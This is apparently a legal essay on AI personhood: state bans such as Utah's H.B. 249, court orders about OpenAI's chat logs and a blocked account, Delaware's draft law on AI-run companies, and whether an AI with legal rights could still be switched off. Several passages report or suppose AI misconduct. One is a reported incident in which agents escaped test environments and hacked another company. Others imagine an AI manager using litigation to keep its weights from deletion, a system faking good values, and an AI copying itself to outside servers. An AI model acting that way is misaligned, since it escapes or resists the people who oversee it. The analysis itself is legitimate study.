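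Conway added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights. She cited a 1983 decision about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners collected money from passers-by in Augusta, Georgia, and objected to buying a business licence. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) quotes the judges' further reason for not letting the owners assert Blackie's right to free speech, that "Blackie can clearly speak for himself," which a judge could say seriously about a chatbot.

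Goldman's question about who is speaking is a problem for a user who wants to stop a developer from retiring a model. If the developer is the speaker, it is no longer willing to speak, and an order to keep the model running might violate its own First Amendment rights. If the AI is the speaker, the user has to show that the law can recognize it as one, which raises the question of personhood again. If nobody is speaking, there is no speech to receive. The First Amendment also restricts only the government. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), discussing a woman's request that a court make OpenAI cut off her stalker's access to ChatGPT, observes that OpenAI could lawfully do so voluntarily, but that a court order requiring it would raise a First Amendment problem.

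Users therefore have a better argument when the government orders the shutdown. In September 2020, users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat persuaded a federal judge in San Francisco to block the Trump administration's ban on it just before it took effect. The judge found serious free-speech questions and little evidence that national security required a complete ban. The app stayed available, and the Biden administration revoked the ban in 2021. TikTok's users lost in January 2025, when the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it shut down in the United States. The Court found that Congress had good reason to worry about China collecting data on 170 million Americans.

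WeChat's users wanted to talk to their families and friends, so nobody doubted that the case involved human speech. Chatbot users would first have to settle the question Conway left open. If they did, they could ask a judge to keep a system running without claiming it was a person, and the government would have to produce evidence that it was dangerous.

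## State laws that forbid AI personhood and the challenge to Utah's

New York's highest court told Happy's supporters to take their case to the legislature, and a Pennsylvania judge left the question of elephant personhood to lawmakers. Some state legislatures have forbidden personhood for animals, rivers and AI. Utah's ban is the most detailed, and the Nonhuman Rights Project sued to overturn it in January 2025.

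### Utah's H.B. 249

Governor Spencer Cox signed H.B. 249 on 21 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 May. Its main section, Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), forbids government bodies to "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of entity. AI comes first on the list, followed by inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, nonhuman animals and any other living thing that isn't human.

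The definitions in Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) make the ban broad. The ban applies to courts, the Legislature, local councils and any agency that can decide cases or make rules, so a Utah city could not give AI systems rights as Toledo tried to do for Lake Erie. "Legal personhood" includes the rights and obligations of both humans and companies, so the ban also rules out corporate-style status for an AI.

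It is less clear whether Utah could give an AI a single right, such as notice before deletion. The Nonhuman Rights Project thinks it could not, because it considers anything with even one legal right a person. But the definition refers to "the legal rights and obligations" of a person, which could mean all of them together. A law requiring developers to store retired models should be allowed on either reading, since it would give developers a duty without giving the models any rights.

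The bill's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, gave Happy's case as one reason for it. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* quotes him telling a committee that "people feel bad it is stuck in a cage" about a beloved elephant in New York City, and that they were trying to get it personhood. Happy had already lost her case in 2022. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that campaigners for the Great Salt Lake opposed the bill because personhood might have helped them get more water to the lake. Representative Norm Thurston replied that giving such things a person's rights "creates a whole morass of problems".

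### Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee

In AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola count four states that have enacted bans: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. The laws differ enough that a petitioner would need to read her own state's closely.

Idaho's law came first, before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The statute says that AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood" in Idaho. Unlike Utah's law, its ban does not mention recognising personhood. A petitioner might therefore argue that she is asking a judge to recognise a person who already exists, not to grant personhood,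 but an Idaho judge would probably see this as a way around the statute.

North Dakota's law may not ban AI personhood. The original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations and government bodies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*, the bill's sponsor said he wanted to stop groups such as the World Economic Forum from doing away with legislatures. Liebman points out that lawmakers removed the prohibition before passing the bill and instead defined "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. A judge there could not easily interpret "person" in a statute to include an AI, but might have more freedom when developing the common law.

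Tennessee's legislature passed SB 837 in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) describes the bill as excluding AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". Those exclusions alone would not rule out the kind of legal personhood a company has. The same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed the bill, and describes it more broadly, as excluding AI from legal personhood altogether.

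### Bills in other states and in Congress

Legislators have introduced similar bills in eight more states. *Ohio House Bill 469* goes further than Utah's law by also declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It would bar anyone from granting them any form of legal personhood and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human.

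In a shutdown case, a declaration like Ohio's could exclude evidence that Utah's ban allows. Utah judges can't treat an AI as a person, but they can still hear evidence that it is conscious. In Ohio, a developer could argue that the legislature had already settled whether an AI is conscious, and that the judge should not hear experts on whether deletion would hurt the system.

*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (Tony Rost, The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's eleven categories word for word. Washington's bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights, so AI was again mostly incidental. Wisconsin's bill failed. Oklahoma's House passed its ban 94 to 2 in March 2026, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) shows the bill still advancing in April. But Alexander and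 Caviola did not count it among the enacted laws in September, and *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (Eger, 2026) reports that most of the state's AI bills stalled that session.

Nearly all of the sponsors have been Republicans, but some Democrats support the idea. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky's House, is proposing a law that would deny AI personhood and bar its use as a shield from criminal liability.

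Congress has not banned AI personhood. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products so that people they harm can sue the companies behind them. The bill presupposes that AI systems are objects but would not forbid anyone to recognise one as a person. President Trump's executive order discouraging state AI regulation seems unlikely to threaten the state bans, because they impose no requirements on developers, who therefore have no reason to complain.

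### The lawsuit against H.B. 249

The Nonhuman Rights Project and Joel Ban, a Salt Lake City lawyer, sued Utah, its governor and its attorney general on 29 January 2025. They asked for a declaration that H.B. 249 violates the state constitution, but did not ask the court to recognise any animal or AI as a person. They also argued in the complaint that lawmakers should not fix the law for all time when human-level AI may be decades away or less.

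The group's main claim was that lawmakers had violated the separation of powers by dictating the answer to every question about personhood, because Utah's judges develop the common law. It made a similar argument under the clause that gives judicial power to the courts. It relied on a 2019 case in which Utah's Supreme Court struck down a rule that made patients obtain a state agency's certificate before suing for malpractice. But that agency was disposing of individual cases, while H.B. 249 sets a general rule for judges to apply, as statutes normally do.

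The state asked the court to dismiss the case on 21 March. In *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof*, the attorney general's office quoted another 2019 decision, in which the same court accepted that the legislature may "recalibrate and even reverse" its common-law rulings. This is a good answer to the separation-of-powers claim. The group also claimed that H.B. 249 unlawfully bound future legislatures. The state had a good answer to that too: they can repeal the law whenever they like.

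The group made a more inventive claim under the open-courts clause of Utah's constitution, which promises every person a remedy for injuries. Lawmakers who abolish a remedy must provide a reasonable substitute or show that abolishing it is a reasonable way to address a clear social or economic evil. The group argued that a pet with money in trust is a legal person, and that H.B. 249 had therefore taken away the pet's right to enforce the trust. The state replied that the clause protects people, and that H.B. 249 does not keep any of them out of court. A human can enforce a pet trust on the animal's behalf without anyone treating the animal as a person, so it isn't obvious that the pet lost anything. An AI would have an even weaker claim, because Utah had never given AI systems a remedy that lawmakers could abolish.

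The two sides also disagreed about whether the group had standing to sue. The group claimed no injury of its own and relied on a Utah rule that let a suitable plaintiff raise an issue of great public importance without one. The state said somebody with a pet trust would be a better plaintiff, and that a new statute, S.B. 203, would abolish this kind of standing on 7 May 2025. In the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* (2025), filed on 4 April, the group replied that S.B. 203 did not apply to lawsuits already under way, and cited a 2006 decision in which Utah's Supreme Court dropped the requirement that the plaintiff be the most suitable one available.

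The state also objected that the case raised a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to decide. The state asked whether dolphins deserve rights more than dogs, and where ants would fit. The group answered that the judge only had to decide whether lawmakers could limit the courts' power, and could leave dolphins and ants for later. The group has the better argument here, since judges routinely decide whether statutes are constitutional without deciding whether they are wise.

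No ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026. Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, expected one more filing from the state in April 2025, followed by a hearing or a decision based on the written filings alone. Rost described the case as pending on 29 June 2026.

If the group loses on standing, the court will not decide whether H.B. 249 is valid, but an AI's supporters might find it hard to bring the next challenge. S.B. 203 requires anyone who asserts another party's constitutional rights to show that the other party has been injured. A supporter suing on an AI's behalf would therefore have to persuade a judge that the AI can be legally injured, and H.B. 249 forbids the judge to recognise it as a person.

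### What a ban would stop

A ban would make little difference to a case like Seth Brunell's, because the Vermont judge turned down his four entities without a ban. It would matter more to a judge who was willing to fill gaps in the law, as Judge Mauricio did for the chimpanzee Cecilia in Argentina. In Utah, such a judge would have to find the statute unconstitutional before recognizing an AI as a person.

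Even a temporary order would be hard to get. Justice Tuitt kept Happy in New York without deciding whether she was a person, but a Utah judge could hardly find that an AI's claim was likely to succeed when a statute forbids AI personhood. The petitioner's best hope would be to challenge the statute and ask the judge to forbid deletion until the court had ruled on it. She could also argue, as the Nonhuman Rights Project did not, that lawmakers may not narrow habeas corpus by defining who is a person, because Utah's constitution forbids suspending the writ except in a rebellion or invasion. Judges in New York and Hawaii have disagreed about whether a legislature has that power.

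The petitioner could also file in another state. California, where several leading developers are based, has no ban, and a Californian order against deleting a model would bind the developer wherever it kept the weights. The U.S. Constitution generally requires states to honour each other's final judgments, so a company could not escape a final Californian judgment by moving its servers to Utah. Tennessee's ban may be more useful in practice to a developer than Utah's or Idaho's, because xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, built its largest data centres in Memphis.

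Suing in federal court would only partly help a petitioner avoid Utah's ban, because federal courts there would normally apply the state's own rules on capacity to sue. But the U.S. Constitution and acts of Congress override state law. The state bans would therefore yield if Congress allowed AI systems to sue or the Supreme Court held that they were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, though neither looks likely soon.

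The bans also do not affect companies or people who sue over their own losses. Alexander and Caviola note that current laws do not address whether an AI may run a company. If a developer sold a model's weights to a company run by an AI, the company could sue as the owner to stop someone from destroying the weights. Ohio's bill would make this harder by barring AI systems from corporate office.

### Arguments for and against bans

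Many sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) explains why the worry is reasonable. If an AI were the legal person responsible for an accident, the victim might have to sue the AI, which could have no money, while the developer kept its own assets out of reach. But a legislature can prevent this without banning personhood, and Kalantry notes that California has barred defendants from arguing that their AI acted on its own. The worry also has little to do with shutdown, since a law could protect a system from deletion and still hold its developer liable for everything it did.

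A better reason for a ban is that personhood could make AI systems powerful. Alexander and Caviola oppose the current bans, but they accept that an AI with property rights might use them to gather wealth and influence, and that a company could create an enormous number of digital voters by copying an AI. Ehrett (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that because law develops by analogy, existing rulings on corporate rights could lead to some form of AI personhood. A ban stops judges from extending the law in this way. It would also let a developer trying to shut down a dangerous system get a personhood claim dismissed quickly.

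Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting. They cite work by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who think AI agents that could own property and make contracts would have something to lose by breaking the law. Nobody has shown that this would work on a real system, so the argument supports keeping the option of granting AI these rights, but not granting them yet.

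Rost objects that none of the bans has an expiry date. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests that a ban should lapse after ten years unless lawmakers renew it, or that a major scientific assessment should trigger a review. Supporters of a ban would give up very little, because the whole ban would stay in force in the meantime. Without such a clause, lawmakers could still repeal a ban, but they might not do so, especially if the only beings it harmed could not vote or sue.

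Kalantry also accuses Idaho and Utah of inconsistency, because both protect human embryos. Idaho's definition of murder includes killing an embryo, and Utah's homicide law covers an unborn child at any stage of development. Some people argue that an embryo should be a person because it could become one, and Kalantry observes that the same argument would support personhood for an AI that might one day resemble a human. When she asked the sponsors for their reasons, they relied on human genetics instead. Brooks told her that "pre-birth entities are persons". She replies that genetics cannot explain why both states treat corporations as persons.

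The charge of inconsistency is not entirely fair, because a legislator can believe that every human organism has rights by nature and that companies have them only because the law finds this useful. The argument from potential is also weaker for AI, since an embryo grows into a child, while a developer usually replaces today's model with a different one. But because Idaho and Utah protect embryos that have no experiences, their lawmakers can't easily defend the bans by saying that nobody has shown AI to be conscious. Kalantry herself thinks today's AI should not be a legal person, mainly because it has no interests of its own and because personhood would make it harder for victims to recover damages from developers.

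A legislature concerned mainly about dangerous systems could pass a much narrower law than Utah's. It could forbid judges from ordering that an AI be kept running, but let them order a developer to store the weights securely. The law would also cover lawsuits by users over their own losses, which a ban on personhood does not affect, and it would not require lawmakers to decide what an AI is.

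## Court orders over AI systems that rest on human claims

A state that bans AI personhood still lets people and companies ask a judge for an order about an AI system. In 2025, at the request of news organisations, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In 2026, at the request of a woman who feared her ex-boyfriend, a judge in San Francisco ordered the company to keep one user's account closed. Neither judge had to consider whether an AI is a person, because the requests came from a person and from organisations.

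### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in Manhattan. They wanted ChatGPT's replies as evidence that it reproduced their articles. In January 2025, they told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that OpenAI was deleting some of those replies and asked her to stop the deletions. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI mentioned its users' wishes and privacy laws, but did not say whether it would save the chats without an order.

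The news organisations asked again in May, with figures suggesting that OpenAI had deleted a significant number of chats. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

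OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it had kept and that saving them was out of proportion to the needs of the case. She refused on 16 May. She had earlier given the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many users did that, the surviving chats would make infringement look rarer than it was. OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its brief, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), it called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein let the order stand on 26 June.

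Wang's authority came from ordinary evidence rules. Anyone who is in a lawsuit, or should expect one, has to keep relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can decide the case against it. Wang asked whether the chats were relevant and whether saving them was proportionate. She did not apply the four-part test for a preliminary injunction, so the news organisations did not have to show that they would probably win or that the public interest favoured them.

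The order bound OpenAI for about four and a half months. Both sides agreed to end it, and in October the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which released OpenAI as of 26 September. The company still had to keep most of the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to go on saving chats from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had named. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised chats, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

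### Weights as evidence

A model's weights are also electronic information, so the same duty could cover them if they mattered to a lawsuit. In the lawsuits over GPT-4o, for example, the families' experts might want to send the model the same messages many times to see how often it gives a dangerous reply, which they could not learn from the old transcripts. OpenAI therefore probably has to keep GPT-4o's weights until those cases end, although it has withdrawn the model from ChatGPT.

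An order to preserve a model's weights should be easier to justify as proportionate than Wang's order to preserve the chat logs. One model's weights take up less space than months of conversations with hundreds of millions of users, and few users would have a privacy reason to want them deleted. But developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and a judge would be unlikely to make them keep every version.

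A lawsuit on an AI's behalf might create the same duty, because the model would be the best evidence of whether it had a mind. If Seth Brunell had served his court papers on OpenAI, he could have argued that the company must keep a copy of the version in which he found his four entities, even though the judge had refused to issue an emergency order. But if the judge dismissed the case because an AI cannot be a legal person, evidence about its mind would no longer be relevant. A developer confident of an early dismissal might delete the model and accept the risk of a penalty. The petitioner would be safer with an explicit order like Wang's, since a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court.

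A duty to preserve evidence would stop a developer from deleting a model but not from suspending it, because a stored model is still good evidence. The developer could switch the model off for every user if it kept one copy of the weights and the software needed to run them, so that experts could test the model later. It could also retrain the model as long as it kept the original. This would still protect an AI with an interest in not being destroyed. If the case is about a character that depends on a chat history as well as the weights, the developer would have to keep both.

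The protection is also temporary. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) quotes Wang telling the parties that her order was "not forever". The news organisations gave up the protection when they no longer needed it, and the people suing over GPT-4o could likewise settle and let OpenAI delete the model. If a model were too dangerous to store, the developer could ask the judge to let the experts finish their tests quickly and then allow deletion.

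### A Hawaii lawyer's attempt to keep OpenAI out

Most people who have asked courts to restrain AI developers want less AI, and they have faced some of the same obstacles as those who want to stop a model from being switched off. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in May 2025, representing himself. He asked a federal judge to ban the company's products from the state until it adopted comprehensive safety measures. He claimed, among other things, that ChatGPT was a public nuisance and a defective product.

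Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* on 17 September 2025. She italicized the tentative words in Hunt's complaint, which said that jobs "could" disappear, tourism faced "potential" disruption, and AI "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. She held that these harms were too speculative to give him standing, and that he had not shown how they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. His expertise did not give him standing, just as the Sierra Club's had not in the Mineral King case. A ban on OpenAI would also have left its competitors free to offer similar systems in the state.

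Otake let Hunt file a new complaint by 8 October 2025, but did not let him revive a claim that applies only to government bodies. It is unclear whether Hunt filed one. He had asked for a temporary restraining order at the start of the case, but that motion lapsed when he rewrote his complaint, and he never filed another motion for one.

Hunt had pointed out that Hawaii's state courts accept expertise and long involvement in a public issue as grounds for standing. Otake replied that federal courts are stricter. Hunt might have got further in state court, although he would still have had to prove his claims. An expert on AI welfare who wanted to stop a deletion in Hawaii should probably file there.

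### One blocked account in San Francisco

The woman who sued in San Francisco said that GPT-4o had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges, including making bomb threats and armed assault. He was found incompetent to stand trial, then left a mental health facility because of what her complaint called a procedural failure by the state.

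According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI suspended the man's account on 8 April, and the woman he allegedly stalked sued the company the next day. She alleged that OpenAI had also blocked the account in August 2025, after its automated system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", but that an employee restored it a day later. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order that required OpenAI to keep the account closed until 6 May, when he would consider a longer injunction. He also ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. What happened at or after the May hearing does not appear to be public.

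Kahn's order was easy to obey because it named one account, which OpenAI had already closed. The woman could also explain what would happen to her if OpenAI reversed its decision again. The company's earlier reversal was good evidence that it might, better than any evidence of risk the Nonhuman Rights Project had when it asked a judge to keep Happy the elephant in New York. A petitioner who wanted to prevent a model's deletion could similarly ask a judge to order a developer to keep its promise to preserve the weights. She would have the best chance if the developer had broken such a promise before.

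### Florida's motion and the November lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a far broader order. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. His grounds include negligence, public nuisance and the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case went to federal court, but a judge there found that he lacked jurisdiction and returned it to the state court, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported in September.

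On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). His main evidence was OpenAI's own statements about the danger. In the motion, he told the company that the attorney general is "answering your cry for help" (Novak, 2026, *Florida Man Wants OpenAI to Stop New Models*). OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models three days earlier and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. No ruling on the motion appears to have become public by early December 2026.

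Florida's consumer protection law lets Uthmeier, as attorney general, seek injunctions on the public's behalf, so he does not have Hunt's problem with standing. He still has to connect a risk to civilisation with laws about selling products honestly and safely. OpenAI's pause could persuade the judge that an order is unnecessary, but Kahn issued one even after OpenAI had done what the plaintiff wanted.

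On 12 November, the non-profit groups Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the five developers from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

The groups sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments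 and hacked another company's platform. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. No defendant had responded by the day after the groups sued, and no court appears to have ruled on the case by early December.

The groups have avoided two of Hunt's difficulties, because they can point to things AI agents have already done and because an order against five leading developers would leave fewer competitors free to carry on. But private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time and other resources to deal with the practice. If the four groups succeed on this basis, an advocacy group for AI systems might try to show that it had spent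 money responding to the deletion of models. It would still have to explain why deleting one's own software is unlawful or unfair.

Kahn's order and Otake's dismissal suggest that judges require much the same of a plaintiff whether she wants an AI system stopped or kept running. She must face a specific harm herself, unless a statute lets her sue for the public, and the order she requests must prevent that harm. A user who swore that he would lose a companion on a known date would have a stronger claim of specific harm than Hunt did. But the woman in San Francisco feared for her life, and a judge would not give the loss of a chatbot the same weight.

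A developer could also face conflicting orders. If a California judge told a company to stop deploying a model and a Vermont judge told it to keep the model running for a user, the company could not obey both. An order to keep the model's weights would not conflict with an order to stop deploying it. The four groups may even need the weights to prove how the systems behave, so a lawsuit meant to stop the development of advanced AI could also stop a developer from deleting the weights.

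### An AI in control of a company

In all these cases, the plaintiff was a human, a state or an organisation run by humans. A company run by an AI could also sue. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since the 2010s that existing American law may already allow such a company. In his proposal, a person sets up a limited liability company as its only member (roughly, its only owner), signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigns. The company has no members left but can still own property, make contracts and sue, so the software can do these things through it without being a legal person.

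The human's resignation is the weak point, because many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days. Critics doubt that an operating agreement can get around this. In another version, two companies own each other, so that neither lacks a member. Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI probably could not start such a company in her state because of the "human touches" in its rules. Her comment does not fully address Bayern's scheme, in which a human starts the company and then leaves.

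Delaware is considering a more closely supervised version. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) managed by an AI agent. The AIC could sue in its own name. Under the draft, the AI agent counts as a "person" in references to the manager, but only for the purposes of that chapter.

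The draft rules out Bayern's ownerless company by requiring each AIC to have exactly one member, which can be a human or a Delaware business but not another AIC. The member may change the agent's abilities and training. An applicant to run an AIC must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent. AICs would exist only in a 30-month trial programme, and officials could suspend a participant or order its AIC dissolved.

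Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and that a legal form gives people harmed by them someone to sue. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that one of the two would run the programme and the other heads the firm building it. On 26 October, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November.

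### Could the company own its manager's weights?

An AIC could hold any kind of property, tangible or intangible, and nothing in the draft seems to exclude the weights of the model that manages it. The company could buy the weights from a developer or train its own model. It could then sue a cloud provider that was about to erase the weights, relying on the same property rules that now let a developer delete its own model. It would need a human lawyer, because companies generally cannot represent themselves, but it would have little trouble establishing capacity or standing. If it had only one copy of the weights, it could also argue that they were unique and that money would not replace them.

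A property claim is a more promising legal route than habeas corpus or guardianship, but also a more worrying one if the system is dangerous. A judge would see an ordinary property dispute and might order the cloud provider to keep the files without asking what the software could do. The provider could oppose the order by citing the danger, but it might know very little about the model. A state can dissolve the company, but officials would first have to notice the problem.

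Few AI-run companies are likely to own the model that runs them. Most would presumably pay a developer for access to a model on the developer's servers, and if the developer retired the model, they would have no better claim than any other customer. A company that downloaded an open-weight model could protect its own copy, but other people would usually have copies too.

Under Delaware's draft, even a company that owned the weights could not easily protect them from its member. The member can replace the agent and, if enough capital remains, transfer the company's property to itself, so it could take the weights and delete them. The member does owe the company duties of loyalty and care under the draft. An AI manager that learned of the plan might have the company sue the member for breaching those duties, much as BINA48 sued Exabit. The member could answer that the draft expressly allows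 it to change the agent, and that it owes its duties to the company, which can continue its business with a different agent.

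## Whether an AI with legal rights could still be switched off

Recognising an AI as a legal person would not settle whether anyone could switch it off. A state can quarantine a person who has every constitutional right, and it can dissolve a company, which is also a legal person. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who now works on AI safety, fears that a right to survival would make it hard to shut down dangerous systems lawfully. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer that American law would permit a mandatory off-switch even for an AI with human-style rights, as long as someone kept what was needed to restart it. They do not think today's language models deserve such rights, and they accept that it may be better to ban building systems that would.

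### Why companies are the easy case

Alexander and Simon first set aside corporate-style personhood. A state can dissolve a company it created, so an AI with that status could still be switched off. The problem arises only if the AI is a natural person, whose basic rights the state cannot withdraw.

This is right about the AI's own rights, but dissolving a company doesn't stop any software. If Delaware dissolved an AI-run company under its draft law, the AI that had managed it could keep running until whoever controlled the servers turned it off. The AI would not be entitled to a hearing, but someone would have to find it before it could be turned off.

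According to Alexander and Simon, an AI would probably have to reason, govern itself, remain the same individual over time and perhaps be conscious to count as a natural person. They would also look for a robust inclination to act morally and an ability to keep promises. A system that nobody could align would probably fail, and its owner could switch it off like any other object. But a system that faked good values well enough might pass. If the state cannot withdraw natural personhood, wrongly recognizing such a system as a natural person would be much harder to correct than wrongly granting it corporate status.

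### Liberty and existence

Alexander and Simon expect an AI person to have a right to "continuity of existence", the counterpart of a human's right to life. This right would protect the system from permanent deletion and let it keep a persistent state and a single identity. Suspension leaves all of this intact if someone keeps the weights and the saved state. The system loses only its liberty, which governments often restrict for public safety.

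Human law has no exact equivalent to suspending an AI, because nobody can stop a person for a month and restart her unharmed. A prisoner lives through her sentence and ages. Alexander and Simon argue that a suspended AI feels nothing and loses no future opportunities. The second claim is too strong, since by the time a system was restarted after ten years, its users might be gone and its skills obsolete.

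Courts have upheld severe restrictions on people without finding that they had done anything wrong. In 1922, the Illinois Supreme Court refused habeas corpus to Jennie Barmore, who ran a boarding house in Chicago. Health officials had confined her to her home because she carried typhoid, although she was not ill herself. In 1987, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed judges to jail defendants before trial on clear and convincing evidence that they were dangerous. States must meet the same standard of evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital.

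Human rights law also requires a restriction to be proportionate, so a government must choose the least restrictive measure that will work. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden for isolating a man with HIV in hospital for about a year and a half without first properly considering milder measures. For a dangerous AI, this rule favours suspension over deletion whenever both would protect people equally well. If cutting off the system's internet access would be enough, even suspension might go too far.

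### Working through *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Due process determines when the AI would get a hearing. Alexander and Simon think that American doctrine already roughly covers the question, through the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge argued that the government could not stop his disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors:

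- the private interest at stake,
- the risk that the existing procedure would take it away by mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguards.

Eldridge lost, mainly because the decision rested on written medical evidence, and because he could have a full hearing later and get his money back if he won.

Suppose a federal agency orders the suspension of an AI person after a warning that the AI is copying itself to outside servers. The private interest is the AI's liberty, which is a serious interest. But the agency has told the developer to keep the weights and saved state, so if the suspension were a mistake, the AI would lose some time but would not cease to exist.

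The risk of a mistake depends on which monitor raises the alarm. Alexander and Simon would leave the monitoring to a specialised AI without personhood, such as the Scientist AI proposed by Bengio's organisation, LawZero. If it watched 10,000 AI persons, one of them dangerous, and caught that one but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would suspend about eleven systems, ten of them harmless. A hearing might free most of the ten. Holding it a few days after the suspension would correct nearly as many mistakes as holding it beforehand, without warning the dangerous system and giving it time to escape.

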